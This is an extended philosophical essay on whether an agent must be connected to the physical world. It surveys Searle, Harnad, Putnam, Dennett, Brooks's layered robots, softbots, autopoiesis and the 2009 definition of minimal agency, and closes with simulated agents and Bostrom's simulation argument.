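Dreyfus thought that programs like SHRDLU would run into trouble outside their micro-worlds. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that a program would understand nothing even if it never ran into trouble. He mentioned SHRDLU as one of his targets, but his main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

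Searle imagined himself doing the program's work in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the three batches are background information about restaurants, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice he answers as well as a native speaker. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he is doing everything a computer would do in running the program. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about things.

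Some of Searle's critics replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another reply, which Searle associated with Yale, bears on connection. It proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the program makes the robot walk about, hammer nails and eat. The robot would then understand, according to this reply, because its symbols would be linked to the things they are about. Searle pointed out that this concedes his main point, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot.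 Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

This answer is weaker than Searle's answer about memorising the rules. The man in the robot doesn't know that his symbols come from a camera, but no single nerve cell in a person's brain knows that its signals come from an eye. He also can't bring the whole system into his head, because the camera and the motors are part of it. If he took over the camera's job, he would have to look at hammers and nails himself, and he might then learn which symbols go with them. Searle could still say that nothing in the robot understands, but someone could now accept the thought experiment and disagree.

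Searle held that giving the locked room cameras and limbs would add no understanding, so his argument can't support the claim that a machine fails to be an agent because it is cut off from the world. He thought a machine could obviously think, since "we are precisely such machines". But he held that thinking requires the causal powers of a brain, which a program can only simulate, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A living brain in a vat would presumably keep those powers, so on his view it might have thoughts and intentions even if a robot walking down a busy street had none.

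How much of this applies to agency depends on the kind of agency. If acting requires beliefs and intentions, as on the standard theory, then a robot without intentional states doesn't act. But the thought experiment is about understanding stories, which neither a bacterium nor a spider can do. It allows that the robot could act in the minimal sense without understanding anything.

### What the symbols stand for

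The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought that Searle had identified a real problem, and that connecting a machine to the world in the right way might solve it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who interpret them. He defined a symbol system as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, combined by explicit rules that depend only on those shapes, where people can consistently interpret the whole system as being about something. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although its behavior fits the rule that the heating should come on below a certain temperature, nothing inside it states that rule.

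Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters that the person can't read. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as people have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. A person with no first language would have nowhere to start. A computer with nothing but symbols is in this second position, and Harnad added in a note that access to the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help. (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later made a similar case about language models, with an octopus in place of the learner.)

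Defenders of symbolic AI, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, usually replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad agreed that a connection was missing but thought this reply left out nearly all of the difficulty. A camera supplies patterns of light, and the hard part is picking out the horses in them. He thought finding the right connection was practically the same problem as explaining cognition.

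Harnad's own proposal starts from the senses. When a horse casts its shape on a person's retina, the brain keeps something like a copy, which Harnad called an iconic representation. By comparing copies, a person can tell that two animals look different without knowing what either is. To recognise a horse, the brain must also discard most of the copy and keep the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse them with. Harnad called the result a categorical representation, and suggested that a neural network could learn the features from examples and corrections. The system then attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can combine the two names to describe a zebra as a horse with stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description, because "zebra"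 gets its link to the world from the simpler words.

Harnad didn't think that the copies or the feature detectors meant anything by themselves, any more than a photograph does. He thought meaning required the whole system, in which grounded names also combine into sentences. He proposed testing for it by checking whether the system could discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, but admitted that passing would not guarantee "subjective meaning". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism applies to neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's problem affects only symbolic programs, and Harnad was hopeful about solving it.

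Whether Harnad solved the problem depends on how much he was trying to explain. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) distinguishes linking symbols to physical things, which was his aim, from explaining how anything can be about anything, and finds that none of the many proposed solutions really does the second. The possibility of error shows why the second is hard. Suppose a detector that responds to horses also responds to cows on dark nights. People would like to say that it has mistaken a cow for a horse, but its symbol could equally stand for both horses and cows seen in the dark, in which case it made no mistake. The causal links are the same on both descriptions, so something else must decide between them.

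Harnad's remedy also counts against the claim that agency needs the wider world. If a program received images from a simulated camera in a simulated field, a neural network could learn to pick out the simulated horses, and the word "horse" would then be grounded in them. The method requires an environment with patterns that the system can learn, but the environment need not be physical. Harnad was concerned almost entirely with perception. He said that movement would be no less important but left it out of the model, so a system could have grounded symbols without being able to act on the horses it recognized.

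### The brain in the vat

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already worked out what happens to reference when a mind's whole environment is artificial. Sceptics use the brain in a vat to argue that nobody knows anything about the external world. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets it out, anyone who knows that they have hands must also know that they are not a brain in a vat, but nobody knows that they are not, because everything would seem the same either way. Putnam replied in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the supposition that we are brains in a vat defeats itself. He imagined that all conscious beings had always been brains in a vat, with a computer feeding them coordinated experiences, and that the machinery had come about by chance, so no scientist outside had ever seen a real tree and told the brains about it.

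His reply depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* calls semantic externalism, the view that what a person's words mean depends partly on things outside the person's head. The steps are as follows:

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if its user has a suitable causal connection with things of that kind, either directly or through other speakers.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no suitable connection with real trees or real vats.
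3. So its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats. If it refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer regularly gives the brain its experiences of vats.
4. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is therefore thinking that it is in one of those computer-generated vats. That is false, because in the world of its experience it is a person with a body, walking around.
5. If someone who is not in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", that is false too.
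6. So the thought is false whoever has it.

Step 2 may look wrong, since the brain is floating in a real vat and would die without it. Putnam answered that the brain's use of every word, including "tree" and "Tuesday", depends on the vat in this way, so the dependence can't make one particular word refer to vats.

Critics have objected mainly to the conclusion Putnam drew from step 6. He argued that because the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false when I think it, I am not a brain in a vat. That follows only if my word "vat" refers to real vats, and a sceptic will say I don't know that it does. The argument also fails for a brain that a surgeon removed from an adult last night, because that brain learned its words among real trees and vats, and the words presumably still refer to them.

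None of the argument's steps mentions action, and the argument doesn't show that the brain can't act. Its third step helps explain how the brain could. When a brain that has always been in the vat decides to raise an arm, the computer changes state so that an arm seems to rise. By Putnam's reasoning, the brain's word "arm" never referred to flesh-and-bone limbs. If it refers to anything, it refers to the feature of the computer that has just changed. So the brain intended a certain change in its environment and brought it about. David Chalmers later defended a similar view of simulated worlds in general.

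The adult's brain still uses the word "arm" to refer to a real arm, which it no longer has. When it tries to raise its arm, it fails, although it seems to the brain that it has succeeded. Its normal past gives it a richer connection to the wider world than the other brain has, yet only the adult's brain fails to do what it intends. It is still trying, though, and it unknowingly changes the computer's state. If trying to do something is itself doing something, both brains are agents.

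A defender of the two-premise argument could reject Putnam's theory of reference and say that the brain born in the vat has no thoughts about anything. But the defender would then need another theory to explain why regular causal contact with real trees gives people thoughts about trees, while regular causal contact with a computer gives the brain no thoughts about the computer. Searle's view would not help, because it puts the source of intentionality inside the brain, where the vat makes no difference.

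### A thermostat with more links

Putnam treats reference as something a word either has or lacks. In his essay *True Believers*, also from 1981, Daniel Dennett described it as a matter of degree, again using the thermostat as his example. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, even if one might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants the boiler on. The same mechanism could be attached to other equipment to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so all one can say is that, for the thermostat, something is too much one way or the other.

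Dennett then gave the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold the room is. With a little geography, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition makes its insides more complicated and reduces the number of other jobs it could do. Nobody could now attach it to a train and expect it to work. In the end there is practically only one way to interpret its internal states, which is that they are about the heat in this room. Dennett insisted that no "magic moment" occurs along the way, and that people differ from the simple thermostat only in degree, though enormously.

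SHRDLU falls near the simple end of this scale, close to the thermostat, even though it can converse in English. If an engineer connected its outputs to a crane and its record of positions to a warehouse full of crates, its states about toy blocks would work equally well for crates. Dreyfus would call this a symptom of having no world. In Dennett's terms, SHRDLU has too few links to the world to fix what its states are about.

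Dennett also held that, even for the simplest thermostat, which boiler its states are about depends on which boiler it is attached to. In his account, then, many links narrow down the kind of thing a system's states could be about, and the actual attachment determines the particular thing. A sealed system could have both. An agent with hundreds of ways of sensing and altering a detailed simulated building would have states about that building, whereas a real thermostat on a real wall would have states about hardly anything. If so, the amount of structure in the links matters more than whether they reach the wider world.

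Critics of Dennett think that successful interpretation is not enough to make something an agent. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", which requires talk of wants and beliefs to unite cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanical explanation covers every case in which it closes its switch, so saying that it wanted the room warmer adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all these cases, but in each of them the animal is doing what it thinks will get it food. The enriched thermostat might meet the condition, because buying fuel and sealing a window have little in common mechanically. The condition gives a reason to think that more links can make something more of an agent, but again it does not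 require the links to extend outside the computer.

### Patients and dreamers

No one has ever kept a human brain in a vat, but some people have lost most of their means of acting on the world. In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) studied 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège who showed little or no sign of awareness after brain damage. Doctors misdiagnose about 40 per cent of such patients, partly because diagnosis relies on movements that a patient may be unable to make. The researchers instead asked each patient to imagine playing tennis or, at other times, walking around a familiar place such as their home, while a scanner measured changes in blood oxygen across the brain. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movement, and imagining a walk activates areas involved in navigation.

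Five of the 54 patients produced the right patterns on request. Doctors at the bedside had found no voluntary behaviour in two of those five. The team then asked one patient yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father had a certain name, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and walking for the other. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. According to Medical News Today, Steven Laureys, one of the researchers, said that scans had been the only workable way to communicate with the patient since his accident.

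The word "tennis" is unlikely to have set off the activity automatically when the patient answered questions, because the cue to respond was the same word each time, whichever answer was correct. He had to remember the code, choose the matching task and keep it up for about half a minute. That looks like guidance in Frankfurt's sense, though no muscle moved. It also happened without a sensorimotor loop, since what he imagined didn't change what he heard next until somebody had analysed the scan. If this was action, an agent doesn't need a working loop with its surroundings at the moment it acts. The results from the 49 patients who didn't respond are harder to interpret. Some may have been unaware, while others may have been asleep in the scanner or unable to follow the instructions.

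Dreamers are cut off in a different way. During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brain paralyses most muscles but not those that move the eyes. Some people have lucid dreams, in which they realise they are dreaming and can then partly control what they do. *The new science of sleep* describes an experiment in which lucid dreamers in a scanner moved their eyes in an agreed pattern to signal that they were about to clench one hand in the dream, and then the other. Their brain activity resembled that of people who really clench their hands.

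In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Konkoly, Appel and colleagues went further and asked the dreamers questions. Four laboratories, in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands, tested 36 people who had learned beforehand to answer by moving their eyes or tensing facial muscles. One sleeper, asked to subtract six from eight, moved his eyes from left to right twice. In 158 attempts, the researchers got 29 correct answers, 5 wrong answers and 28 unclear replies. The other 96 attempts got no response. All the correct answers came from 6 people, so the ability is uncommon, or at least hard to produce in a laboratory. But the sleepers had not heard the questions before, so their correct answers are hard to explain as reflexes.

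The clenched hand in the dream is a better example of action without movement than the eye signals, which are real movements. The dreamer decides to clench the hand, feels it close and can open it again, while the real hand lies still. This resembles acting in a simulated world, except that the dreamer's own brain produces the dream, and it is debatable whether something a brain produces for itself counts as an environment.

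Both studies count against the idea that an agent must be moving its body or changing its surroundings whenever it acts. They don't show that a person could act with no connection to the world. The patients and the dreamers could still hear, and their bodies still supplied their brains with blood and sensation. They had also spent years moving about among other people. The experiments relied on that experience, because participants had to understand the question, know what tennis is or remember the code. A brain that had never had contact with the world could not pass either test, even if it were an agent.

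## Robots, software agents and self-maintaining systems, 1986 to 2009

### Robots built in layers

SHRDLU needed no sensors because it could read the positions of its blocks from a record that was always right. Robots in real rooms had no such record, so their designers tried to give them one. A typical mobile robot of the early 1980s took in images, built a model of the room from them, planned a route through the model and only then moved. If somebody shifted a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a design that did not use such a model.

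His first robot of this kind had three layers of control. The lowest kept it from hitting things. Sonar sensors around its body measured the distance to nearby objects, and the layer treated each object as a force pushing the robot away, with closer objects pushing harder. With only this layer running, the robot stood in the middle of a room and moved away when somebody came near. The middle layer made it wander by choosing a new direction at random every ten seconds or so. The top layer picked out distant open places and headed for them. All three ran at once. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept working, so a robot heading for the far end of a corridor still swerved around a person who stepped into its path.

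In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) called such robots Creatures and reported that they ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each layer of a Creature's control system links sensing directly to acting and exchanges little with the other layers. Another of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from desks. Its fingers closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between them, and its arm drew back once the fingers had a grip. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot would carry that off too.

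*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) named situatedness and embodiment as the two cornerstones of this approach. A situated system responds to what is happening around it now rather than working from a description. An embodied system has a physical body through which the world affects it. Brooks pointed out that a machine can have either without the other. An airline's booking system is situated because its answers change as people buy seats, but it has no body and only exchanges messages. A paint-spraying robot in a factory has a body but may repeat the same movements whether or not a car is in front of it. In one sense, the booking system is better connected to its surroundings than the robot.

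Brooks wanted both, partly because the only way to show that a robot's design copes with real conditions is to run the robot in them. His main reason for giving robots a body, according to the website CogSci Summaries, was that the world "grounds regress". One part of a program may take its meaning from another part, and that part from a third, but the chain has to end somewhere, and Brooks thought it ended where the body meets the physical world.

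Engineers have a good practical reason to distrust simulations. A designer who writes both the robot's program and its simulated surroundings can easily leave out whatever the robot couldn't handle, such as a smooth wall that deflects the sonar pulse so that no echo returns. But this doesn't show that a robot in a simulation does nothing. The point about regress doesn't show it either, because the chain might end in a simulated environment, just as a program could learn the word "horse" from simulated horses.

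Brooks's critics mostly questioned how much his method could achieve. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. One possible answer is that later robots of the same kind, as Brooks described them in *New Approaches to Robotics*, used plans, goals and learning while keeping a tight link between sensing and action. The dispute hardly matters for minimal agency, since even an earwig would count as a minimal agent.

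### Robots made of software

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought Brooks had drawn the wrong lesson. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he argued that even if researchers should study complete agents in real environments, robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. Operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments in them cost less, and researchers don't have to spend years on cameras and wheels before reaching the problems that interest them. He called programs that work in such environments softbots, short for software robots.

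*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a fully working softbot, or software robot. It acted by sending mail, transferring files and logging in to other computers, and it sensed by using early internet search services. Suppose a user asks it to send a memo to a colleague at another university, without giving an address. The softbot can't plan the whole job beforehand because it doesn't have the address. It has to run a search, read the result and then decide what to do next. If the search returns two people with the same name, it needs another step to tell them apart. Etzioni's group came to study this kind of problem, in which an agent has to plan with incomplete information and mix planning with action.

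Unlike the blocks world, the softbot's surroundings were not arranged for its benefit. Other people delete files and switch off machines while it works, so its information can be wrong and its actions can fail. It has a sensorimotor loop without a body, and the loop extends well beyond the computer it runs on. This has been enough to refute Premise 2 of the two-premise argument, on the sensorimotor reading, since the early 1990s. It does not refute Premise 1, because the softbot is connected to the wider world.

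Brooks could answer that people had already done the hardest part of the softbot's work. The softbot's world is already divided into named items, and a search returns an address as text, whereas a robot's camera returns only patches of light. Etzioni considered the mechanics of perception peripheral, but for Stevan Harnad, picking out the horses in those patches was nearly the whole problem of what symbols mean. But this difference concerns how a system comes to refer to things. A bacterium doesn't have to pick out objects either, because it detects little more than rising and falling concentrations of chemicals.

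### An agent with respect to an environment

By the mid-1990s, computer scientists were calling so many programs agents that the word was becoming less useful. A leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that every program qualifies if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Another definition required purposeful action "in the real world", which excluded software altogether.

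Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires an autonomous agent to be in an environment and part of it. The agent must sense that environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because the payments it calculates don't normally change what it receives next, and because it runs once and then waits for somebody to restart it. A spell checker that goes through a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might pass. Sumpy, a program that works within a computer's file system, passes. It lists the files in a folder, moves to another folder, compresses or backs up what it finds, and pauses when the computer is busy.

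Franklin and Graesser conclude that "systems are agents or not with respect to some environment". Their example is a robot with only visual sensors, which is not an agent in a place without light, even though the robot itself has not changed. This supports the claim that every agent needs an environment, but not the claim that it needs the wider world, because their examples of agents include artificial-life programs, which exist only on a computer's screen or in its memory. The program that plays Breakout in a sealed computer would also count as an agent.

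The robot in the dark also shows a difficulty with the definition. One might say that the robot still has the capacity to act and lacks only the opportunity, just as a person who can swim is still a swimmer on dry land. The patient who answered questions by imagining tennis is a more serious case, because he had no working loop at the time. If he was acting, the definition is too strict in requiring a loop, at least at every moment. Franklin and Graesser do allow that a thing can be an agent for part of its existence, and mention the sea squirt, which swims as a larva and later fixes itself to a rock.

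Their phrase "its own agenda" leaves more unexplained. They accept both evolved drives and goals that someone else designed in, so a thermostat counts as an agent, as they acknowledge. They also count each layer of Herbert's control system as an agent, since each senses, acts and has a task. Whether Herbert is one agent or several then depends on how an observer divides it. A better theory of agency has to explain what makes something a single system and what makes a goal its own.

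### Systems that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela offered an answer for the single system, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. A self-producing system is a network of processes that produces components, which keep the network going and mark it off from its surroundings. In a living cell, enzymes help make the membrane's molecules, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. If either process stops, the other eventually stops too. Kant had said something similar about a tree and its leaves, but Maturana and Varela stated the idea abstractly enough for others to program it.

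They denied that organisms have inputs or outputs at all, as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden explains in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998). In their view, events disturb the system and it compensates, but its resulting state does not indicate whether the cause was inside or outside. Only an observer can tell the difference. A cell needs its surroundings because it has to take in matter and energy, but it need not represent them or have information about them.

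Maturana and Varela also denied, at first, that living things have purposes, so self-production was not yet a theory of agency. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the artificial life researcher Ezequiel Di Paolo explained that a system either keeps producing itself or falls apart, and nothing in the definition of self-production makes one situation better than another for a system that is still intact. A cell that could survive some drying out would meet the definition even if it did nothing as the water ran low.

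Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it acts to reverse the dangerous changes before it reaches that limit. The cell would have to respond to losing water while it still had enough. This gives it something like a reason to act now, whereas self-production alone allows only survival or death. Hans Jonas had traced purposes to an organism's need to keep itself going, and with adaptivity, that need could guide a particular movement.

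### The bacterium and the thermostat

Di Paolo built these ideas into the 2009 paper *Defining Agency*, written with Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde. *Defining Agency* criticizes existing definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, for using words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. It proposes three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for minimal agency.

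Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings by what it does. A pen, some paper and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If observers had to draw every boundary, the paper argues, somebody would also have to draw the boundary around each observer, and the explanation would never end. This argument shows at most that some systems must mark themselves off, so a critic could still deny that everything that acts must do so.

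Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. They also considered statistical measures of which side influences the other. During the fall itself, however, a person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips off it move in nearly the same way. They settled on the idea that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction, which they express in three formulas:

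- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) means that the rate at which the system's state S changes depends on that state and on the state E of its environment.
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E) means that the environment's state likewise depends on both. In each formula, Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact.
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q, means that during some period T the system's own state changes some of those conditions.

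The first two formulas are symmetric between S and E, and the last one introduces the asymmetry. Before the jump, the diver's legs push against solid ground. A few muscle movements then change the conditions so that gravity takes over. The environment typically makes no such change on its own behalf. The paper acknowledges that the person who builds the model often decides whether something counts as a condition or as an ordinary part of S or E.

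Normativity requires the system to regulate the interaction according to a goal or norm that comes from the system itself. An agent can fail at what it is doing, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the individuality and asymmetry conditions, because the person's body produces them, but they don't meet this one, because they serve no norm of the person's own. By contrast, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standards, but the kitten isn't acting as an agent because the mother is the one doing the warming.

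According to the paper, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient passes all three tests. It is an individual because it produces and repairs its own membrane and internal chemistry. It also drives its own movement, using energy from its metabolism to rotate long filaments. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs between tumbles last one and a half seconds when sugar is increasing and one second when sugar is decreasing. A run towards the sugar covers 30 micrometres and a run away from it covers 20, so each pair of opposite runs leaves the bacterium 10 micrometres nearer, about five times its own length. It has changed the conditions of its interaction with the water by changing how often it tumbles. This regulation serves a norm, because without food the processes that make up the bacterium would stop.

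The last of these claims is less secure than it looks. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food, and ignores others that it uses well. Its receptors respond to the chemical whether or not the cell benefits. Barandiaran and colleagues limit their example to swimming that depends on metabolism, and they leave open how to treat useful reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism. *E. coli* has another receptor that responds to the state of its energy supply, which fits the example better. But when it follows a chemical that it can hardly use, the norm seems to come from natural selection, and such a norm is not so obviously different from one that an engineer built into a machine.

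The thermostat does much worse on these tests. "The thermostat" can mean the metal strip, the box on the wall or the whole heating system, depending on what somebody wants to talk about. None of these makes or repairs its own parts, so the thermostat fails the test of individuality. It might pass the test of asymmetry, since closing the switch changes how the heating system and the room affect each other, though this depends on how one builds the model. It fails the test of normativity because a person set the temperature, and a cold room is no worse for the thermostat than a warm one.

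Suppose the thermostat hangs in a mountain hut where a hard frost would crack its case. By keeping the hut warm, it protects itself. It still wouldn't meet the full definition, which requires a network of processes that each depend on at least one other, help sustain at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The thermostat's parts don't run down in that way, and the frost threatens it only from outside.

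This demands much more than a sensorimotor loop, which Herbert, the softbot and the Breakout player all have. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that sensorimotor coupling alone is too weak. An agent's identity must be at risk, and its actions must help to counter that risk. For a living thing, this means it always needs matter and energy from outside, which gives Premise 1 serious support when connection is read as material exchange. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still starts from protocells that maintain themselves far from equilibrium.

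But the 2009 paper treats life as sufficient for agency and not as necessary. The self-maintaining processes could be habits or patterns of activity in a nervous system. A habit may persist only because the animal keeps exercising it, and weaken if the animal stops, so it has a way of breaking down that isn't starvation. The paper presents this as a nearly unexplored opportunity for robotics. It also has an awkward consequence, since nail-biting sustains itself in this way and nobody thinks that the habit is an agent in addition to the person who has it. What the general definition demands is that a system depend on its environment and be able to fall apart. It defines that environment as whatever processes outside the system affect it and are affected by it, and doesn't add that they must be physical. (Researchers have since applied the three conditions to ChatGPT.)

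### Could a program fall apart?

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of self-production in 1974. Boden describes a 1977 version by Milan Zeleny, which has about twenty rules. Particles move around a flat grid. When a catalyst particle meets two particles of raw material, called substrate, it turns them into a link. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring, or membrane, around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and any loose links can't, so new links build up inside. Links in the membrane occasionally disintegrate, but the loose links inside can fill the gaps before the catalyst escapes.

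When Barry McMullin and Varela returned to the 1974 model in 1997, they found that the published description had left out a rule that stopped loose links inside the membrane from joining one another. Without this rule, the links clumped together and couldn't repair the membrane. The model's success thus depends on rules that its programmers had to get right, but that isn't an objection in itself, since a living cell also depends on chemical laws it didn't create.

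Maturana and Varela accepted that the simulated cell was a self-producing system but denied that it was alive, because they required a living thing to produce itself in physical space. Boden, whose paper came out in a shorter form in 1999, reached the same conclusion by asking what metabolism is. In the weakest sense, metabolism means only depending on energy. Every simulated creature does that, since it disappears if the computer is switched off. In a stronger sense, an individual has its own supply of energy and spends it on what it does. Elmer and Elsie, two small robots that the neurologist Grey Walter built around 1950, came close to this because they stopped wandering to recharge their batteries. A simulated animal's "energy level" is only a number.

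Biologists use "metabolism" in a stricter sense. An organism metabolises when it uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body, stores some of the surplus and converts it when needed. Boden argues that nothing virtual can do this. Her main example is the norns, furry animals in the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, which had simulated brains and 255 simulated chemicals. Players taught them words, protected them from predators, and in some cases mourned them when they died, but norns had no real glucose to burn. Boden also denies that the robots of her day had bodies in the full sense, because she holds that a body is something an organism makes and maintains.

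Boden is convincing about metabolism, because a process that by definition transforms matter can't take place in a world without matter. But her conclusion is about life, and she grants that some robots are autonomous in a significant sense, so her argument leaves room for an agent that isn't alive. To rule that out, one would have to show that agency is like digestion, which a computer can only simulate, rather than addition, which a computer really performs. The 2009 definition treats agency as a form of organisation, which makes it closer to addition.

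Boden also weakens Jonas's contrast between machines, which survive being switched off, and organisms, which don't. Some seeds and spores may have lain frozen for centuries with no metabolism, and Boden would still not call them dead if they could start again. Maturana and Varela had to disagree, since for them any interruption of self-production was death. If Boden is right, being able to pause and restart a program doesn't show that the program has nothing to lose while it runs.

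Randall Beer, who studies simulated animals and their behaviour, examined an even simpler candidate, the glider, in a series of articles from 2004 onwards. The glider is a moving pattern of five squares in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other squares are off at the next step. At each step, two of the glider's squares go off and two other squares come on, and after four steps the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal.

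Beer analysed the glider in the Game of Life as a network of processes that produces itself and its own boundary. Whether a square is on depends on its neighbours, and a square that is on by itself goes off at the next step, much as the 2009 definition requires isolated processes to run down. Beer divided the disturbances the glider could meet into those that destroy it and those that leave it intact or turn it into another form of itself, and worked out how it responds to each. He offered this as a toy model for making the theory exact, not as a discovery of life inside a computer.

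The glider can break down, and it exists only as long as it stays active, but it takes in no matter or fuel. A system can therefore be precarious without material exchange, although the two go together in a cell. The glider still isn't an agent by Di Paolo's standard, because it does nothing to steer away from danger. It moves into a collision, which it may or may not survive, exactly as it would move across an empty grid.

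A program could in principle add what the glider lacks. By 2009 Keisuke Suzuki and Takashi Ikegami, among others, were simulating cells that moved and produced their own membranes. If such a cell changed its movement in time to keep its membrane supplied with substrate, it would seem to satisfy individuality, asymmetry and normativity together. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped that their definition would one day let a researcher determine whether a simulation contained an agent without knowing what its variables stood for, a hope that would make little sense if only physical systems could be agents.

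One way to exclude the simulated cell is to require that an agent do physical work to hold itself together. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* later used this requirement in its case against algorithms. A simple Game of Life program checks every square at every step, so the computer does about as much work for an empty grid as for a glider, and the glider does nothing to power the computer or maintain its chips. No pattern in a sealed system would meet the requirement, however lifelike its behaviour. But need and risk were the reasons for thinking that a thing must maintain itself in order to have goals, and the simulated cell has a version of both under the laws of its own world. A defence of the requirement therefore has to explain why only physical self-maintenance gives a thing something to act for.

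## Agents that exist only in a simulated world, 2003 to 2026

### What survives simulation

Someone who thinks an agent must physically maintain itself may reply that the simulated cell has nothing to maintain, because there is no cell. John Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet makes this reply look obviously right. If simulating agency, like simulating rain, doesn't produce the real thing, then a simulated agent does nothing, however lifelike the simulation.

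Some things, unlike rain, are real even when a computer simulates them. A computer really adds, and a program that simulates a chess player may really win the game. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher David Chalmers, who counts a calculator in a virtual world as a real calculator if it performs calculations. Rain has to be made of water, but a calculation can be carried out in many materials, as long as its results depend on its inputs in the right way.

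Juul objects that games and virtual worlds always copy their originals selectively. This is true, but it matters only if the copy omits something essential. A virtual calculator, for example, has no weight but still calculates. Whether a simulated agent lacks anything essential depends on what agency is. On Franklin and Graesser's definition, it need not. But if an agent must do physical work to hold itself together, a simulated agent lacks that essential work. On Searle's own view, a simulated agent would also be unable to perform any action that requires intentions.

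The storm comparison also fits some programs better than others. A computer model of a bacterium imitates something that exists elsewhere, so one can ask whether the imitation is the real thing. The program that plays Breakout doesn't imitate another player. The bricks are simulated, but the program itself is real.

### If we turned out to be simulated

The strongest argument that an agent need not be connected to the wider world starts from the possibility that we ourselves live in a simulation. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate whole populations of their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to do so, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

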